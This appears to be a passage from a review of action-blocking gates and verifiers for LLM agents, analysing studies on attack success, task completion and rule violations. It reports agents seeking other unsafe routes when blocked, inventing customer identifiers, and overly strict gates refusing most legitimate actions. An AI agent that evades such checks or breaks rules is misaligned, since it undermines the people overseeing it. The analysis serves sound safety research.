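Suppose two agents both make plain payments when there is no gate. The company then installs a gate to block plain payments but forgets to cover the overnight batch. One agent switches to the keyed payment. The other submits the invoice to the batch, and the bank may still pay twice. Records from before the gate couldn't have shown this difference. Ray proves the general result that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour without a gate, together with the gate's error rates, doesn't determine how well the agent and gate will work together.

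In an experiment with a small agent, over 949 runs without a gate, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate cut attack success to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions and task completion fell to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of actions and left completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but the fall in attack success to 3.2% could have been due to chance. On 389 matched tasks, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, while five others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate stopped 29, while 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but they show that a company can't estimate a gate's benefit by counting the bad actions it would have blocked in old records.

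### Does blocking stop the work?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas and colleagues, describes a single study in which a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. The survey attributes this to agents looking for other unsafe routes when the verifier blocks one, and gives the finding its lowest certainty rating.

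The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,970 runs of two small open models on simulated airline and shop requests. In some runs, the agent acted directly. In others, the same model also served as a verifier, which read the company's rules and could reject any action before it took effect. An automatic audit then checked for broken rules, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity or using an invented customer number.

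| Model and task | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was at most 2.6% without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one, so these results do not show that blocking caused the low rate. Total completion also hardly changed. The verifier's clearest drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

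The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, and the study describes it as a share of unsafe proposals in one place and a share of runs in another. The figure is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7% of that model's shop runs. After three rejections by the verifier, the system carried out an action anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs, and only one of those completed its task. About 290 runs with a verifier completed the task while breaking a rule, so the verifier seems to have approved the violation in nearly all of them. It seems more likely that the verifier missed most of what the audit counted.

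Sah and colleagues give evidence that agents recover badly from a rejection. They report that the agent failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. When the verifier rejected an action three times in a row, it gave the same reason each time. The agent never corrected the problem, so more attempts would not have helped.

Blocking actions can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* replaced the language model verifier with four short programs, called gates, that looked up the booking and checked the proposed change against the airline's rules. The gates raised the small model's single-run success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs found the same gain. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved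 from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

The two studies differ in whether an agent can break a rule and still complete the task. In the airline test with the four gates, a forbidden cancellation left the booking in the wrong final state, so the task failed. Blocking the cancellation met the avoidance requirement and left the goal achievable. In *The Verifier Tax*, an agent could invent a customer number and still end with the right booking. Blocking such an action prevents the agent from completing the task unless it then finds a permitted way to do it.

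The invoice example has the second kind of rule. Policy B pays 99.9% of invoices correctly. If a gate blocks every plain payment and the agent switches to the keyed payment only one time in five, the gate prevents one duplicate per thousand invoices but leaves about 800 unpaid. A designer can avoid this by having the gate replace the plain payment with a keyed one, or by handing every blocked invoice to a person. Training the agent with the gate in place should also help, because the agent learns what to do after a rejection. With ProbGuard, agents likewise completed more tasks when they were warned than when they were stopped at the same threshold.

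The strictness of the gate is a separate choice. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that a verifier that refuses everything is safe but useless, and recommends setting a minimum level of safety and then permitting as many correct actions as possible. It treats an unnecessary refusal as recoverable, which is true only if the agent or a person then recovers from it.

Each rule also needs to be checked separately. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time. All four let an action through if the gate crashed. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but a gate that guards payments should block the action when it can't complete its check.
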